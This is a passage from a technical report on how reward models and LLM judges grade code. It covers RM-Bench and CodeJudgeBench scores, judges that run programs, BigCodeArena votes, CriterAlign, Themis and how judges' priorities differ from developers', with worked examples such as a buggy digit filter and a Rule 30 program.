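| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

This experiment supports the idea behind judgment diffusion better than the token counts do, because it measures accuracy. Pasting every resource into the prompt lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, while letting the same model choose among the resources raised it by 2.3. A judge can evidently do worse when it has to consider everything at once. Selection may not account for the whole gain, though, because Skill-RM takes more steps than a plain prompt and Chen and colleagues did not give the plain judge equal computation.

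The highest RM-Bench score in the comparison is from the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that outputs a score without generating text. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on more than 20 million preference pairs, compared with roughly 50,000 for BR-RM. The version built on Qwen3-8B scores 82.6%, 10.2 points lower than the Llama version, so changing the base model can matter far more than adding a second pass. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model also scored well above BR-RM on RubricBench.

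Judges that score high on the usual benchmarks do not always do well on other tasks. Chen and colleagues compared judges on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge ranks responses by how closely they follow instructions. Scores are Kendall correlations, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 0.13, and RRM-32B only 0.07 (about 54% of pairs ranked correctly). Qwen3.5-27B with a plain prompt scored 0.41 (about 71%), and Skill-RM scored 0.52 (about 76%).

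## Grading code for correctness

Most of BR-RM's lead over the single-pass judge RRM on RM-Bench comes from code. The 14-billion-parameter BR-RM is ahead by 4.8 points on code, 3.6 on chat and 0.7 on maths, and behind by 1.6 on safety. A judge's choices are also easiest to check on code, because anyone can run the two programs it compared.

### Pairs made with unit tests

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench's code pairs from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 short programming problems in six languages, or 984 prompts. They had GPT-4o answer each prompt several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and ran the answers against unit tests, which call a program with fixed inputs and check its output. They dropped the prompts that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and kept one passing and one failing answer for each of the remaining 228.

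GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge can't choose correctly just by recognising the stronger author. The errors tend to be small, since GPT-4o could solve every remaining problem. In one pair, the user wants a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected answer uses Python's built-in `round` and wrongly states that it rounds halves away from zero. `round` takes halves to the nearest even number, so the program returns 14. A judge could catch the error by knowing how `round` works or by testing the user's example, but will miss it if it relies on the answer's explanation.

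As in the other domains, GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, once in a plainer style and once in a more concise one. Liu and colleagues do not describe rerunning the tests on the rewritten programs, so a rewrite may occasionally have fixed or broken one. The styles differ less in length for code than for chat. A concise correct answer averages 503 tokens and a fully formatted one 664 for code, compared with 40 and 423 for chat. Style still affected the scalar models of 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right in 75.9% of code comparisons when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and in 30.7% when the wrong answer did.

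### The scores on code

Jiao and colleagues list these scores for RM-Bench's code pairs, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Type | Code (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 56.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 63.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | One pass | 66.8 |
| RRM-32B | One pass | 75.0 |
| BR-RM-8B | Two turns | 77.0 |
| BR-RM-14B | Two turns | 79.8 |

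None of the 15 scalar models in their comparison reaches 60% on code. But a newer scalar model shows that a judge can assess code without writing. Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.8% on RM-Bench overall. That score is a plain average of four domains, so even if the model were perfect on the other three, it would have to score at least 71.2% on code.

BR-RM-14B's lead over RRM amounts to about 11 of the 228 prompts. If each prompt counts once, the standard error of either score is nearly three points, and some prompts repeat a problem in another language, so the lead is only weak evidence that BR-RM-14B grades code better. It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the second turn, because Jiao and colleagues report the score of the merged, single-pass version of BR-RM only for RM-Bench as a whole.

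### Two programs with "identical" logic

Jiao and colleagues describe one BR-RM judgment in detail, the C++ case in which turn 1 found no critical issue in either response. The user asks for a function, `unique_digits`, that takes a list of positive integers and returns, in increasing order, those with no even digits.

In turn 1, the judge found both responses sound on its three chosen criteria: Implementation Capability, Computational Precision and Instruction Adherence. It noted one difference in the `main` function, the part of a C++ program that runs first. Response 1 had a working `main` with some example calls, while Response 2's `main` was commented out, so it would not run.

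In turn 2, the judge treated accuracy as critical to the task, so it ranked correctness first and presentation last. The responses tied on correctness, but the judge preferred Response 1 because its active `main` function made it more complete and let the user verify the examples immediately.

In every pair in RM-Bench's code section, one answer failed its tests, so this pair cannot be a fine distinction between two correct programs, as Jiao and colleagues present it. If the logic of the two programs really is identical, something else must have caused the failure. They do not state which response was labeled correct, so their account doesn't show that BR-RM got the pair right.

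The code's logic may differ between the responses, and BR-RM may have missed the difference in both turns. If so, turn 1 flagged nothing for turn 2 to check, and turn 2 judged the responses on presentation.

Alternatively, Response 1 may have failed because of how the test program was put together. HumanEvalPack's C++ tests have their own `main` function. If the RM-Bench team pasted each answer in front of the tests unchanged, Response 1 would have produced a program with two `main` functions, which does not compile. It would then have failed because it included the `main` function that BR-RM rewarded. This is only a conjecture, since Liu and colleagues don't describe how they combined answers with tests and may well have removed any `main` function first. If it is right, BR-RM's verdict counts as an error even though most users would be just as happy with Response 1. Any such pairs would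 also limit the score of a judge that understood the logic of every program perfectly.

### A bug for the second turn to find

The published case contains no real bug for the second turn to examine, but a constructed example for the same request shows how the second turn could handle one. Suppose the two responses differ only in the helper function that decides whether to keep a number and in the `main` function, which is again active in Response 1 and commented out in Response 2.

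```cpp
// Response 1
bool keep(int n) { return n % 2 != 0; }

// Response 2
bool keep(int n) {
  while (n > 0) {
    if (n % 2 == 0) return false;
    n /= 10;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after division by 2, and it depends only on the last digit. Response 1 therefore checks the last digit and ignores the rest. Response 2 checks the last digit, removes it and repeats until no digits are left. For the input {15, 21, 4}, the programs do the following:

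| Number | Digits Response 1 checks | Response 1 | Digits Response 2 checks | Response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 5 | Keeps it | 5, 1 | Keeps it |
| 21 | 1 | Keeps it | 1, 2 | Drops it |
| 4 | 4 | Drops it | 4 | Drops it |

Response 1 returns {15, 21}, and Response 2 returns the correct answer, {15}.

Suppose also that Response 1's `main` function demonstrates the program on {15, 33, 1422, 1}, the first example in the original HumanEvalPack problem. It prints {1, 15, 33}, which is correct because 1422, the only number with an even digit, also ends in an even digit. A single-pass judge might write that both responses filter and sort the list, find that the demonstration gives the right output, and choose Response 1 because it is ready to run.

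With two turns, the judge has to list issues with each response before it gives a verdict. It might flag that Response 1 tests each number only once instead of looping over the digits, and that Response 2 would wrongly keep 0 because its loop never runs for that input. In turn 2, it tests Response 1 with 21 and confirms the bug. It dismisses the issue with 0 because the user said the integers are positive. Response 2 wins on correctness, and the commented-out `main` function no longer affects the verdict.

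A single-pass judge that tried 21 would reach the same verdict. A two-turn judge can still write "None identified" twice, as BR-RM did in the real case, and then choose the buggy program because of its presentation. The two-turn format probably makes the judge more likely to look for a bug before it forms a preference, but catching this one depends on trying an input such as 21.

### Harder problems and stronger authors

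HumanEvalPack's problems are short and easy by current standards. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, with answers from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 5,352 pairs of answers cover three tasks. In code generation, the judge picks the program that solves the problem. In code repair, it also receives a faulty program with its error message, and picks the fix that works. In test generation, it chooses between two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose output is right.

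The evaluation covered 26 judges, which were not allowed to run any code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the two results were averaged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Type | Generation (%) | Repair (%) | Tests (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
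| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 72.4 | 73.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, trained to judge | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No long reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No long reasoning, trained to judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar, trained on code | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |

Every judge without long reasoning stayed below 60%. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, beating judges with 70 billion parameters that had been trained to judge. The gap between judges with and without long reasoning is much wider here than on RewardBench, where RRM and the same judge answering immediately were less than a point apart. These problems give a judge a lot to work out, and a program's behaviour is hard to guess from its appearance.

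Training a model to judge did not help it judge code. Four of the models have a common origin in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Further training | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging responses | 63.1 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 66.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Maths problems, then code | 73.9 |

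Training models to solve problems raised their grading accuracy by up to nine points, while training them to judge lowered it slightly. At 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 scored five points lower than the model it started from. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data for training judges mostly reflect general preferences and contain too little code. The prompts may also matter, since RM-R1 used its own, while the general models were prompted to write a reference solution before comparing the answers.

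Jiang and colleagues published before BR-RM existed, so they did not test it. They did test Qwen3-14B, the starting model for the larger BR-RM, which scored 71.2% with no training as a judge. Part of BR-RM's strength on code may therefore come from Qwen3. Comparing the two on these pairs would show whether the two-turn training improves that ability or reduces it, as RM-R1's training seems to have done.

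The test-generation task most closely resembles checking a suspected bug in the second turn. To confirm that 21 breaks Response 1, a judge has to know what the function should return for that input. RM-R1-14B picked the right expected output only 56% of the time on these problems, so its notes about a bug could easily rest on a wrong calculation. A model that can write a correct program for a task may also still misjudge other programs for it, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) found with CodeJudge-Eval, an earlier benchmark they built.

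### Ties, order and authorship

Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each program alone, from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring program as the judge's choice. About half the pairs tied. The last two columns below compare this method with pairwise judging on the same code-generation task, counting half the ties as correct.

| Judge | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Tied (%) | Right if ties are split (%) | Pairwise (%) |
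| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

For Qwen3-14B, ties account for most of the difference. When it gave the two programs different scores, it was right 86% of the time, and splitting the ties leaves it only 3.5 points behind its pairwise result. The other three judges lose more. Seeing both programs probably helps because their differences suggest where to look for a bug. A judge that reads only the last-digit version of `unique_digits` has to notice that a loop is missing, whereas a judge that reads both versions can see that only one has a loop.

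Pairwise judging is sensitive to order, and swapping the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14 points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the correct program came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first in code generation but second in code repair, so no fixed correction would work for it. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

Sensitivity to order does more damage when a judge has to pick one program out of several. Jiang and colleagues took five candidate programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B are about equally good on single pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. But on candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded on 29.9% of the problems and Qwen3 on 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger position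 bias.

The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Averaged over twelve judges, it was about 79% for programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65% for programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap must reflect difficulty, since a stronger coding model makes subtler mistakes. But the ranking of the judges also changed with the model that wrote the code, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influenced the judges.

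The text around a program helped the judges a little. The same judges averaged 71.4% when they read the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the code without comments. Explanations evidently inform judges more often than they mislead them, though they can mislead, as the false claim about `round` shows. A comment that states a wrong assumption can even make the bug easier to find if the judge checks the assumption.

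### Judges that run programs

A judge with a code interpreter can answer the `unique_digits` question by calling both functions on {15, 21, 4} and reading the results, instead of tracing the code by hand. BR-RM has no interpreter, but some newer judges do.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced TIR-Judge, a judge trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code while it reasons about a response. It beat judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% in pointwise judging and 7.7% in pairwise judging. When picking the best response from a list, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 4, a far larger model. Another version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned to use code through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples to imitate.

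ReVeR, the judge whose rubrics come from the task alone, also has a Python interpreter. Liu and Wang let it decide which criteria need a program. It combines those checks into one program and reads the output before scoring each criterion. It can run up to three programs per response in case one fails. If the evidence for a hard rule is insufficient, the response gets no credit for that rule. In ReVeR's training examples, the larger teacher model ran a program for 59% of the responses.

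The college question from earlier in the report also required the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and Response B had 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with one line of Python and preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM applied the same rule from its rubric, but it can't run code and failed to count the letters correctly. It chose B every time, in both response orders, and in one order its output incorrectly stated that only B had enough.

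This kind of check concerns the text of a response, such as its length, its format or the words it must avoid. It is not the same as running a program that the response contains. None of the eleven test sets in Liu and Wang's main comparison is about code, so their results are only indirect evidence on code grading. They do show where a tool helps:

| Judge | Runs programs | IFEval pairs (%) | RM-Bench chat (%) | JudgeBench reasoning (%) |
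| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRM-32B | No | 60.2 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| TIR-Judge-8B | Yes | 83.0 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| ReVeR, 4B | Yes | 83.3 | 65.4 | 72.9 |

The two small judges with tools beat RRM by more than 20 points on the IFEval pairs, which test instructions that a program can check. RRM wins easily on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the wrong answer contains a factual error that can't be looked up with a Python interpreter. Grading code for correctness should be more like grading the IFEval pairs, because a program can also test how code behaves.

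A judge needs training as well as an interpreter. Qwen3.5-4B, the model ReVeR started from, averaged 57.0% over the eleven test sets with the same tool and procedure before training, and 68.1% after training on the examples. A correct result doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since the judges that Brown and colleagues tested had tools and still deferred to false notes.

### When tests are missing or weak

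RM-Bench and CodeJudgeBench could label their pairs because the problems came with tests, but most requests for code don't include any. A judge with an interpreter can still run the examples in the user's request, and for the rounding function that would be enough. To test anything the examples don't cover, it has to invent inputs and work out the correct outputs itself. On CodeJudgeBench, even Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong expected output in about a fifth of the test-generation pairs. A judge that makes this mistake will fail a correct program, and the failed test will look like strong evidence that the program is wrong.

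When comparing two responses, the judge can run both programs on many random inputs until it finds one where the outputs differ. It then needs to know the right answer only for that input. On {15, 21, 4}, the two versions of `unique_digits` return {15, 21} and {15}, so the judge only has to decide whether 21 contains an even digit. Running the programs would serve the purpose of turn 1 by finding a specific place to look, and the judge could concentrate on that question. The method can't detect a bug that both programs share, and it can't settle cases where the request allows several different outputs.

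Running both programs on random lists would also help with the pair that Jiao and colleagues published. If the outputs matched on thousands of lists, that would be good evidence that BR-RM was right about the programs' logic and that the failed test had another cause. The judge would need a C++ compiler. With only Python, it would have to translate the programs first and might fix a bug in the process.

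Weak tests cause a different problem, because a program that passes them may still be wrong. The last-digit version of `unique_digits` fails only on numbers that end in an odd digit and have an even digit somewhere else. Among the 90 two-digit numbers, 20 are like that. If a test suite consisted of five random two-digit numbers, the chance that it missed the bug would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{90}\right)^5 \approx 0.28$$

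The last-digit version passes the original problem's first example, as the demonstration in Response 1 showed, but fails the second, {152, 323, 1422, 10}, because it keeps 323 when the correct answer is an empty list.

A developer therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, provided that the test program itself works. If a benchmark labels a program correct because the tests missed its bug, a judge that finds the bug may lose a point. To reduce this risk in CodeJudge-Eval, Zhao and colleagues started with 5,000 problems and dropped any that had too few test cases. The minimum ranged from just over 20 for introductory problems to just over 80 for interview questions, and only 457 problems were left. RM-Bench's pairs depend on the tests in HumanEvalPack, which descend from an earlier benchmark, HumanEval. Other researchers have since added many more tests to HumanEval because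 the original ones let faulty programs through.

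## Grading code when correctness is not the only question

Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in ways that matter to users. To find duplicates in a list of 100,000 names, one program might compare every pair, which takes about five billion comparisons, while another stores each name it reads and needs only 100,000 lookups. One program might paste a visitor's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker insert commands, while another passes the text separately as data. One might name a variable `uc`, while another uses the clearer `user_count`. If the user asked for a one-line fix, a response that rewrites the whole file doesn't follow the request, even if the code works.

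These qualities are harder to measure than correctness. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. A conventional readability model did slightly better on Java, at 0.31. In the few studies that measured energy use, the ranking of human and model-written code differed between a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi. Security involves a trade-off, since many techniques for writing safer code cut a model's joint score for function and security by more than half. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training data for code models mostly leave out how people weigh such qualities against each other.

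### Votes on running programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects those overall judgments through a website that runs the code. A user enters a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site shows both results at the same time so a faster model gains no advantage. Users can play a game, click through a web page or edit the code before voting for A, B, a tie or "both bad". They can also vote separately on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design.

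The site gathered more than 14,000 conversations in five months, some of them from 15 volunteer experts. Zhuo and colleagues built a benchmark, BigCodeReward, from the 4,731 votes on conversations that had at least two turns and code that had run. A judge has to predict whether the user preferred response A, preferred response B or voted for neither. In the part of the data that later researchers used for testing, about 12% of the votes were for neither, and a judge that always answered A would score 45%.

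The judges below saw each pair with and without execution results, which could include text output, error messages and screenshots.

| Judge | Code only (%) | With execution results (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Most judges gained five to nine points. The gain was largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4% to 76.5%, presumably because a picture of a diagram shows most of what a judge needs to assess it. InternVL3 got much worse, so a judge also has to be able to use the evidence. Even the best judges had less information than the voters, since a first screenshot doesn't show whether a button works.

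### Criteria, ties and swaps

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind EnGRICH, designed a judge for these votes in *CriterAlign*. It gives an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a series of prompts and does not train it. The model first reads the request, both programs and the execution results, and writes 16 to 20 criteria for that pair. The prompt asks for single, checkable properties on which the programs could plausibly differ. The model then compares the programs on each criterion:

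$$v_i = J(x, a, b, e, c_i), \qquad v_i \in \{A, B, \text{tie}, \text{insufficient evidence}\}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $a$ and $b$ are the programs, $e$ is the execution evidence and $c_i$ is the criterion.

A tie may mean that the programs are equally good, or that the criterion is too broad to distinguish them. The model therefore uses its explanation of the tie to split each tied criterion into two narrower ones. It drops any new criteria that repeat or contradict existing ones, and judges the programs on the rest.

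Like BR-RM's second turn, this re-evaluation depends on the first result, but CriterAlign re-examines criteria on which the responses tied, whereas BR-RM follows up faults it has found. In the C++ case from the previous section, BR-RM had no fault to follow up. CriterAlign's prompt has the model split a tied correctness criterion into specific test cases, which might have exposed a difference. However, the model cannot run those test cases, and requiring it to look for differences may lead it to invent one between equal programs.

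Next, the model judges every criterion again with the programs in the opposite order. CriterAlign discards any criterion on which the model's preference changes. Finally, the model rereads the whole case with the remaining verdicts and chooses A, B or a tie. Its instructions are to look for decisive differences rather than simply count criteria.

Suppose a user wants a script that draws a bar chart of monthly sales, and a reward model compares two programs that both run. The model starts with four criteria. When the order is swapped, the verdicts still use the programs' original names.

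| Criterion | First verdict | Swapped order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monthly totals are correct | Tie | – | Split into the next two |
| Months without sales appear on the chart | B | B | Kept |
| Refunds reduce the total | Tie | Tie | Kept |
| The month labels are readable | B | B | Kept |
| The colours and title look good | A | A | Kept |
| The code is easy to change | A | B | Discarded |

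On the original four criteria, A leads two to one. Splitting the tied criterion shows that A leaves out months without sales, and the swap removes A's advantage on ease of change. B now leads two to one, and the final judge would probably choose B because a missing month matters more than the colours.

The swap check reduced the verdicts on the test pairs from 75,177, about 20 per pair, to 55,511. That is a cut of 26%, although the paper gives the number removed as 25,464, or 34%. The published shares imply that the check removed a third of the verdicts for A, the program shown first, but fewer than 2% of those for B, the program shown second. Many wins from first place therefore depended on the position, while a program that won a criterion from second place nearly always won it from first place too.

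### Guidance from disagreements

The remaining part of CriterAlign gives the judge guidance on how people tend to weigh criteria. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of BigCodeReward to produce it. They had the judge predict each vote and explain its choice, then gave a model the real votes and had it write the voters' likely reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised from these records where the judge and the voters differed. The reasons attributed to voters are therefore a model's guesses, though the votes on separate qualities give them some support.

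The resulting guidance has a general section and one for each of six categories, such as games and scientific computing. Its main point is that voters care more about visual results than about code structure or efficiency, but for scientific tasks it puts correctness and efficiency first. The text is uneven. For example, its advice on diagrams includes checking for "smooth animations".

### What each part adds

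On the 3,785 test pairs, the full system scored 66.3%, compared with 60.4% for the same model making one holistic judgment. Each row of the table changes or adds one part. The two RRD rows use Shen and colleagues' method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One holistic judgment | 60.4 |
| RRD, each program scored alone | 55.0 |
| RRD, programs compared on each criterion | 61.8 |
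| Splitting of tied criteria replaces RRD's splitting | 62.2 |
| General guidance added | 63.6 |
| Swap check added | 64.6 |
| Category guidance added (full CriterAlign) | 66.3 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the total gain is clearly real, but the gains from some individual steps may be noise. Splitting ties, the step most like BR-RM's second turn, adds only 0.4 points.

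Guidance matters more. With both kinds of guidance, the single holistic judgment scored 64.4% and achieved about two thirds of the full gain without any written criteria. In the criterion pipeline, guidance helped most when every stage received it. Accuracy was 63.4% when only the stage that writes criteria received guidance, 64.6% when only the stage that judges them did, and 65.2% when both did. Leaving the category guidance slot empty gave 64.9%, so the content of the guidance accounts for most of the last step.

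Pipelines that evaluated each program separately did worse than the holistic judgment. The four methods that Li and colleagues reproduced scored between 48.1% and 55.0%, not far above the 45% for always answering A. These pipelines mark one program at a time on yes-or-no criteria, so two programs that both handle errors get the same mark even if one does it much better. Replacing the weighted sum of marks with a final comparison by a language model did not fix this, and RRD still scored at most 53.3%. Graded scores might lose less information, but the experiment did not include them.

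Kimi-VL-A3B, a much weaker judge, also improved, from 46.5% to 60.7%, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 57.7% to 64.5% with guidance it had written itself. On WebDevJudge, a separate set of preferences about web pages, the criterion pipeline raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.0% without guidance. Guidance from BigCodeReward added only 0.7 points, so some of that guidance may reflect the preferences of BigCodeArena's voters rather than those of developers in general.

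CriterAlign calls the model several times for every pair. Splitting and filtering tied criteria one at a time would have taken 96,571 calls on the test set, and batching cut this to 10,908, or about three per pair. Li and colleagues do not give a total, but if each other stage takes one call, CriterAlign makes about eight calls per pair, compared with one for the holistic judge. They did not compare CriterAlign with a vote among eight holistic judgments. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a little over twice the size, scored 66.2% on the full benchmark in a single call.

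### A preference that was really about correctness

Li and colleagues illustrate CriterAlign with a request for a C++ program that displays Rule 30 as text. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The holistic judge chose Solution A because it was simpler. CriterAlign chose Solution B, which the paper credits for its coloured output, handling of edge cells and stable layout.

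Solution A, as printed in the paper, does not implement Rule 30, although the paper presents the comparison as a choice between two reasonable designs. The table shows the next state for each combination of left neighbour, cell and right neighbour, where 1 means on.

| | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
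| Solution A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Solution A gets three of the eight cases wrong, and running both programs makes the difference obvious. Starting from one live cell, Rule 30 grows into an irregular triangle, but Solution A prints a single mark that moves one step to the right on each line.

CriterAlign therefore reached the right verdict largely for the wrong reasons. One of the five criteria in the published evidence is whether the program applies Rule 30 consistently, and the paper attributes B's win on it to how B treats the edges. That treatment has no effect on B's output, because the program stops after 20 steps and the pattern needs 30 to reach an edge. Another criterion rewards B for letting the user change the settings while the program runs, although neither program allows this, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The model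 used twenty specific criteria and a check in both orders, but it did not compare eight lines of code with the definition of the rule.

### Naming the quality in the prompt

A developer who already knows which quality matters can specify it in the reward model's input. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models to judge five qualities of code: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. The models cover C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. They are scalar models, but each score depends on the request, the program and an instruction that describes the quality to judge.

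Of the training examples, 65% listed one quality, 20% listed all five and 15% listed none. Many of the more than 350,000 code pairs came from GitHub changes in which a developer edited a single file for one clear purpose, such as fixing a security hole. The version after the change counts as the better one. Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs from similar changes in other projects and from existing datasets.

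| Quality | Themis 8B, quality named (%) | Themis 8B, no qualities named in training (%) | Athene-RM-70B (%) | CE-RM-4B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 91.8 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 66.6 |
| Speed | 83.7 | 80.8 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Memory use | 92.0 | 91.0 | 77.2 | 39.1 |
| Readability and maintainability | 86.1 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 44.2 |
| Security | 93.3 | 91.9 | 78.3 | 42.2 |
| All pairs | 89.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 57.2 |

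Athene-RM-70B had the highest average of the earlier models, but its accuracy was 20 points lower on speed than on correctness. A version of Themis trained only on correctness pairs still had this gap, scoring 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed and 62.3% on readability. Accuracy varied little between programming languages, from about 88% to 92% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Naming the relevant quality in the prompt helps modestly, and it helps most for readability. When the prompt listed all five qualities instead of only the relevant one, the same model scored 88.2%, which is 1.6 points lower. This difference is limited evidence that Themis follows its instructions, because the benchmark labels each pair for only one quality. A stricter test would use pairs in which one program is faster and the other is easier to read, and check whether the preference reverses when the instruction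 changes.

CE-RM, which writes its criteria from the task alone, did poorly here. Paul and colleagues blame the coarse scores that generative judges write, and find the problem worst in judges that also propose their own rubrics. If two programs both score 8 out of 10, neither wins, which may explain why CE-RM fell below 50% on three qualities. CriterAlign also writes its own criteria but compares the programs directly, so CE-RM's weakness may come more from scoring programs separately than from its criteria.

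### What developers weigh differently

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied how judges' priorities differ from those of developers at work. It used about 500 developer choices from each of three settings: completions that appear while a developer types, edits to selected code, and answers in a chat. Thirteen judges saw each pair of options in both orders and predicted which one the developer chose.

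| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only (%) | Agreement of other people with the developer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 68.1 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3 |
| Edits | 56.1 (Skywork Critic) | 66.7 |
| Chat | 67.4 (Atla Selene 1, 70B) | 70.0 |

The judges' figures are inflated because they exclude every pair on which the verdict changed with the order of the responses. Atla Selene gave a consistent verdict on only about a third of the chat pairs. The human figures come from a sample of 30 examples, but they suggest even other programmers often cannot predict which edit a developer will prefer.

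To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues compiled ten criteria for each setting, partly from a language model's comparisons and partly from engineers' comments. GPT-5.1 marked which response did better on each. They then fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. In simplified form,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

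where $s_i$ is 1 if the first response is better on criterion $i$, −1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\beta_i$ measures how much the criterion counts, so subtracting the developers' weight from the judge's gives the gap between them.

For completions, five judges gave explicit, clear code less weight than developers did, with gaps from −0.50 to −0.92. Four gave more weight than developers did to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour, with gaps from 0.52 to 0.69. Greater clarity multiplies a completion's odds of winning by some factor, and GPT-5's gap of −0.50 means that its factor is 0.61 times the developers' factor. In one case, the developer chose a completion that wrote out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred one that left it implicit.

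In chat, four judges overvalued explanations of the code by 0.28 to 0.36, and three undervalued detail specific to the user's field by 0.63 to 0.74. The judges varied more on edits, where DeepSeek-R1 undervalued clarity by 0.53 and Llama-3.1-70B by 0.43, but Skywork Critic overvalued it by 0.49.

Across the three settings, Mittal and colleagues found 8 criteria on which the judges as a group differed significantly from developers, and 35 significant gaps for individual judges. Thirteen judges and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons, so about 20 such gaps would appear by chance at the 95% level. Agreement among the judges is limited evidence of a real gap, because every gap for a criterion uses the same estimate of the developers' weight. If that estimate is too high, all the judges will seem to undervalue the criterion. The pattern for completions is plausible but needs a larger sample.

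### A menu or criteria for each task

BR-RM's menu is a poor fit for these comparisons because none of its eight abilities covers speed, memory use or maintainability. A judge would have to grade them under Implementation Capability. Menus designed for code also have gaps. Themis has no entry for visual design, and the five qualities that BigCodeArena's voters could rate do not include security.

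Criteria written for each task can cover all of these, but comparing programs on such criteria was only 1.4 points more accurate on BigCodeReward than judging them holistically. Adding guidance on what people value produced a larger gain. That guidance is a short set of priorities for six kinds of task, so it is closer to a menu than to criteria written for one request. Support Vector Rubrics reports a similar result, in which the weights of the criteria mattered more than their wording.

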